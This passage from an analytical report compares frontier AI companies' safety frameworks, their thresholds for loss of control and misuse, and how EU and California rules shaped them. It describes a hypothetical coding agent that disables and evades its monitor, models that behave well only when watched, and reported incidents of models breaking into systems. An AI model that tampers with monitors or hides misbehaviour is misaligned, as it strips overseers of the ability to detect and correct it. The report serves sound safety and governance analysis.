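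OpenAI's general rules for interpreting tests are better. It treats the ability a model shows in one round of elicitation as a minimum, since users may later get more out of the model. OpenAI also says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies a similar principle to loss of control. Its stealth threshold is a "Tracked Capability Level", a new category for risks that are significant but not yet severe. The GovAI researcher considers the stealth threshold arguably the most important of the new levels, but criticises the framework for defining it vaguely and giving too little detail about which evaluations would show that a model had reached it.

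Google DeepMind also uses propensity unusually directly in deciding whether to accept a model's risk. It may accept the risk from a model that has reached the stealth level if the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for significant harm. This gives the company a strong reason to run propensity evaluations, but it could also lead the company to accept a model's risk because the model behaved well in tests it recognised as tests.

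Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines loss of control by the loss of two abilities that staff need to keep control: testing a model before deployment and monitoring it afterwards. Meta uses this definition because it considers it too hard to list every disaster that could follow. Staff could lose the ability to test if AI research moved faster than their evaluations, or if tests consistently failed to predict behaviour in real use. They could lose the ability to monitor if a model disabled its monitors or learned to behave well only where monitors could see it. This approach is useful because each failure suggests an experiment that staff can run now.

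The December version of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) sets the clearest numerical standard, but a very weak one. To be deployed, a model had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, which compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The limit on dangerous answers to restricted questions about biology and chemistry was ten times stricter, at 1 in 20. Lying under pressure is also only loosely related to whether an agent would copy itself or resist shutdown.

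In June, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) replaced this text with one organised around the Code's four risks. The new framework omits both numerical limits and the names of all the benchmarks, and doesn't explain why. xAI added sandbox tests of agents, which resemble the dangerous situations much more closely than a question-and-answer test about honesty does. But the framework includes no pass mark for the sandbox tests, so an outsider can't tell which result would stop a release.

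xAI may have kept numerical thresholds in the fuller framework that signatories of the Code send to the AI Office. If so, the regulator is better informed than before while everyone else knows less.

### The tampering agent under these frameworks

The hypothetical coding agent from earlier sections is an example of why these differences matter. When testers told it to disable its monitor without being caught, it succeeded in 3% of attempts. In ordinary work without that instruction, it tampered with the monitor in 5% of tasks (50 of 1,000).

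OpenAI's second tier requires a model to evade detection reliably. A 3% evasion rate does not meet that requirement, so the agent would stay below the tier. The 50 cases of tampering would affect the decision only through OpenAI's overall judgement of the remaining risk.

Google DeepMind would ask whether it could rule out the agent significantly undermining human control. The agent occasionally disables its monitor undetected, which is a good reason to answer no. The agent would then reach the stealth level, and the company could consider the 50 cases directly when it assessed the agent's propensities. But the definition includes no number, so staff who thought a 3% success rate was reassuring could answer yes.

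The case fits one of Meta's scenarios almost exactly, because the agent disables a monitor. Meta would still have to decide whether deploying the agent could "substantially contribute" to a loss of monitoring. If Meta decided that it could, it would deploy the agent only with safeguards it had tested.

None of this would have affected the deployment threshold for loss of control in xAI's December framework, because MASK doesn't test for tampering. Under the June framework, a sandbox test could detect the behaviour, but xAI would decide only after the test how much of it was acceptable.

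The same agent could trigger a formal assessment at one company and only a discussion at another if their thresholds differ. To make results comparable, regulators would need to standardise the threshold as well as the test.

### More exact thresholds for misuse

Meta's misuse thresholds are much more exact. For hacking, it gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple challenges. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category within ten attempts, Meta rates the risk moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates the model high-risk until it has completed harder tests, such as breaking into a network of several machines without setting off an alarm. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a model would need only a 13% chance of success per attempt to reach the 75% threshold, because 1 − 0.87^10 is about 0.75.

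Meta gives an example of the biology safeguards it would require on a high-risk model. The model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical jailbreaks. An exact threshold isn't necessarily strict, since a model could meet the second one while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the adversarial questions. Meta may set a higher standard where the danger is greater.

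xAI's December framework allows a simple count of named tests. The count below includes each test once and classifies it by what its score measures.

| Kind of metric | Tests in xAI's December 2025 framework | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Content | None | 0 |
| Misuse capability | Virology Capabilities Test, WMDP, BioLP-bench, Cybench | 4 |
| Safeguards | Internal test of restricted biology and chemistry questions | 1 |
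| Propensity or autonomy | MASK, a sycophancy test | 2 |

Five of the seven tests concern misuse, which fits the claim that familiar metrics dominate. But the count is a poor measure of effort. WMDP is a ready-made multiple-choice test that a company can run with little effort, while a realistic sandbox for an AI agent might take a team months to build, and each would count as one. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, Google DeepMind's framework and xAI's June framework name no benchmarks, so the same method would score all three at zero.

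### What system cards report

Company reports on individual models contain more results than the frameworks do. Meta promises a preparedness report for each new frontier release, describing undesirable behaviour that training encouraged, such as scheming or reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating). It also promises to publish a description of how its models should behave, covering honesty, accepting shutdown and not seeking power coercively, and to report how well each model follows it. Outsiders could then judge Meta's propensity results against that description.

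Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* includes content safety results, but not as evidence about catastrophic risk. Meta first presents its evaluations of the risks its framework covers, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. These evaluations informed its launch decision. Meta then discusses content safety and the model's general behaviour as additional considerations.

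OpenAI distinguishes less sharply between misuse and misalignment. GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance if it has the right tools. In its *Safety overview*, OpenAI says it strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". It also isolated its internal systems more strictly and encrypted saved copies of the model. A hacking evaluation thus led OpenAI to add safeguards that should also help against loss of control.

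OpenAI (2026) updated some of the system card's alignment evaluations after publishing the card and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Because tests can change like this, alignment scores from different cards may not be comparable. If a company makes a test harder, a better model could get a worse score, so the company should also run the new version on an older model.

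A falling rate of observed misbehaviour can also mislead if monitors are catching a smaller share of cases. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong commentary on the system card, supports OpenAI's decision to monitor widely for misalignment, including in internal use, but expresses concern about a model that misbehaves less often while getting better at hiding what it does. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 2% of tasks and monitors catch 90% of those cases, while a new model misbehaves in 3% and monitors catch only 40%. The observed rate falls from 1.8% to 1.2% even though the true rate has risen by half. A system card would therefore be more informative if it gave the monitor's detection rate beside the count, for example from a test in which staff told the model to misbehave secretly.

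The number of pages a system card devotes to alignment is an equally poor guide. A company can fill ten pages with charts from an automated test, while an investigation that took months may take up only one paragraph, part of it redacted. Readers also can't tell from the length how much the work cost.

### Alignment work before the duties applied

The laws cannot have caused alignment assessments that companies had already promised or carried out. The clearest early example is Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which came before the final Code, SB 53 and the start of the AI Act's duties. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison posted on LessWrong, the policy committed Anthropic to developing an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them. The Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's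 evaluations of scheming and misalignment in its 2026 index.

Before April 2026, Google DeepMind's safety framework had a separate section on misalignment, which the company called exploratory. The April version covered misalignment together with AI research and set out how the company would decide whether the risk was acceptable. Reporting duties may have encouraged the company to make its approach more definite, but it was already working on misalignment.

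The evidence from xAI is harder to interpret, because European law might explain its measurements of deception and sycophancy even though California's SB 53 cannot. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) covered both as tendencies that might make loss of control more likely. xAI published it on 20 August 2025, before California enacted SB 53 but 18 days after the AI Act's duties began for new models.

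When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. On this view, the law could make a difference by keeping a company publishing the same evaluations it published before. Comparing the company's publications from before and after the law took effect would not detect that difference.

### Changes that followed the laws

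Meta's new framework section on loss of control is the best candidate for a change the laws encouraged. Its earlier *Frontier AI Framework* was tied to voluntary commitments the company signed in May 2024. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI* describes loss of control as a new section of the framework.

Two details suggest that California's SB 53 influenced Meta's framework. The law requires developers to address models that get around oversight during internal use, and Meta's framework now covers models that disable or evade their monitors. Meta also plans to give authorities a summary of risks from internal use where appropriate, much like the one SB 53 requires for Cal OES. But Meta presented the update as a response to its models becoming more capable, and since it says it wants to build "personal superintelligence", it would have had good reason to study loss of control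 even without the law.

Harmful manipulation is a better test, because the Code requires companies to assess it and SB 53 does not. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, and xAI signed its Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

| Framework | Signed the safety chapter | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for SB 53 and the Code | Yes | Included | Included, as exploratory |
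| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Yes | Included | Included, as exploratory |
| xAI, December 2025, for SB 53 | Yes | Included | Not a category |
| xAI, June 2026, following the Code | Yes | Included | Included |
| Anthropic, announced for SB 53 and other rules | Yes | Included | Not in the announced list |
| Meta, version 2 | No | Included | Not among its three areas |

Loss of control, which both sets of rules cover, appears in all six rows. Manipulation appears in only three, all from signatories. The two xAI rows are especially useful because they show the same company under each set of rules. The framework xAI wrote for California covered malicious use and loss of control, and the company added manipulation when it followed the Code six months later.

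Six frameworks from five companies are a small sample. Google DeepMind added manipulation in September 2025, two months after the Code's publication, but attributed the change to its work with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practice (Google DeepMind, 2025). Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the laws influenced which risks companies put in their frameworks.

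The wording shows European influence too. xAI's June list of evaluation methods, which includes question sets, red-teaming and model organisms, matches the Code's list almost word for word. Google DeepMind uses several of the Code's expressions, including "risk acceptance determination" and "post-market monitoring", though it doesn't name the Code as a reason for its changes. The GovAI researcher thought the new structure made it easier to see how Google carries out some of its regulatory obligations.

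Companies can easily copy the Code's language, but it is much less certain that doing so changes what they measure. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, gives no tiers for it, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than evaluations beforehand. Google DeepMind has one exploratory threshold for manipulation and says research on it is at an early stage. The Code led both companies to address the risk, or at least gave them another reason to, but neither company's framework names a test for it.

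Loss of control may follow a similar course. The laws have probably helped keep it in every major framework, but how well companies measure it may depend on how the AI Office follows up on its first requests for information. If companies change their tests in response to the Office's questions, the before-and-after evidence will be easier to interpret than it is now.

### Thresholds that companies don't want to cross

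A threshold can become less reliable when crossing it triggers a firm consequence. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had dropped some binding commitments from its voluntary policy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original, said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which includes his account, blames a system in which companies write their own rules and judge whether they have followed them.

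This is another form of the incentive to avoid a bad test result. Removing the consequence weakens that incentive, but then the company can learn that its model is dangerous and carry on. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse changes made in version 3.0 of the policy.

Anthropic had argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. It changed its own policy openly, and that policy was separate from the compliance framework that the law enforces. The episode shows that a company can still change a lot outside that framework, but it doesn't show that the law failed.

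An outside evaluator could relieve some of the pressure by deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Google DeepMind's guarantees this. OpenAI "may" seek outside input, and Google DeepMind involves outsiders when it considers this appropriate or is required to.

### Safety cases

OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model's risk is acceptable. OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

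Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that a safety case can use, and each needs different measurements:

- **Inability:** the model can't cause the harm. The company needs capability evaluations with strong elicitation.
- **Control:** the model might be able to cause the harm, but safeguards would stop it. The company needs to attack its own safeguards and measure how often its monitors miss something.
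- **Alignment:** the model is unlikely to try. The company needs propensity evaluations, and a reason to believe that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

METR agreed with Anthropic's risk rating mainly because of what the model could not do, an argument that weakens as models improve. OpenAI can no longer make that argument about hacking in general, because GPT-6 Astra has reached the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. A safety case for a similar model would have to show that the safeguards work or that the model is unlikely to misuse its ability, preferably both.

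Safety cases could therefore lead companies to measure alignment more than a list of required risks would. If a safety case is missing a step, its conclusion doesn't follow, which is a more serious problem than the embarrassment of an empty section in a framework. However, the company judges its own argument unless an outsider reviews it.

Google DeepMind already requires a safety case, a full argument for why a model is safe, when a model reaches one of its Critical Capability Levels, including those for accelerating or automating AI research. Its level for stealth, the ability to evade oversight, is only a Tracked Capability Level, which triggers a risk assessment but not a safety case. A model could therefore become stealthy enough to worry the company before anyone had to write a safety case.

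The law may have influenced OpenAI's decision, since a good safety case would supply much of the justification that the Code requires in a Model Report. But the decision also followed two incidents that would have given OpenAI strong reasons to tighten its reviews even without a legal requirement. Its models had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access.
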